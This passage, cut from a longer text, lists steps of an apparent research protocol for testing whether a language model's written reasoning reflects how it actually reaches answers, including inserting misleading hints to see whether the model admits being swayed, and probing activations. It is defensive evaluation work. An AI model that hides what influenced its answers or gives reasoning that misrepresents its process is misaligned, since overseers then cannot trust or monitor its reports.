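3. Change one number before that point and calculate what the answer should become. Force an answer in one run and let the model continue in another. Count the answers that follow the change, stay the same or become something else.
4. For steps that seem important, sample continuations from just before and just after the step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses 50 per step, which gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.
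5. Insert a hint toward a wrong answer in some traces and a neutral sentence in others. Check how often the answer changes and whether the model mentions the hint when asked for its reasons.
6. If a program can check the steps, count the right answers with invalid traces. Include problems harder than those in training.
7. If the activations are available, train a probe on them and a second classifier on the text of the problem alone. Only the probe's advantage over the second classifier suggests that the model has done more than read the question.
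8. Repeat the tests on the checkpoints before and after each training stage, with the same problems and token limits.
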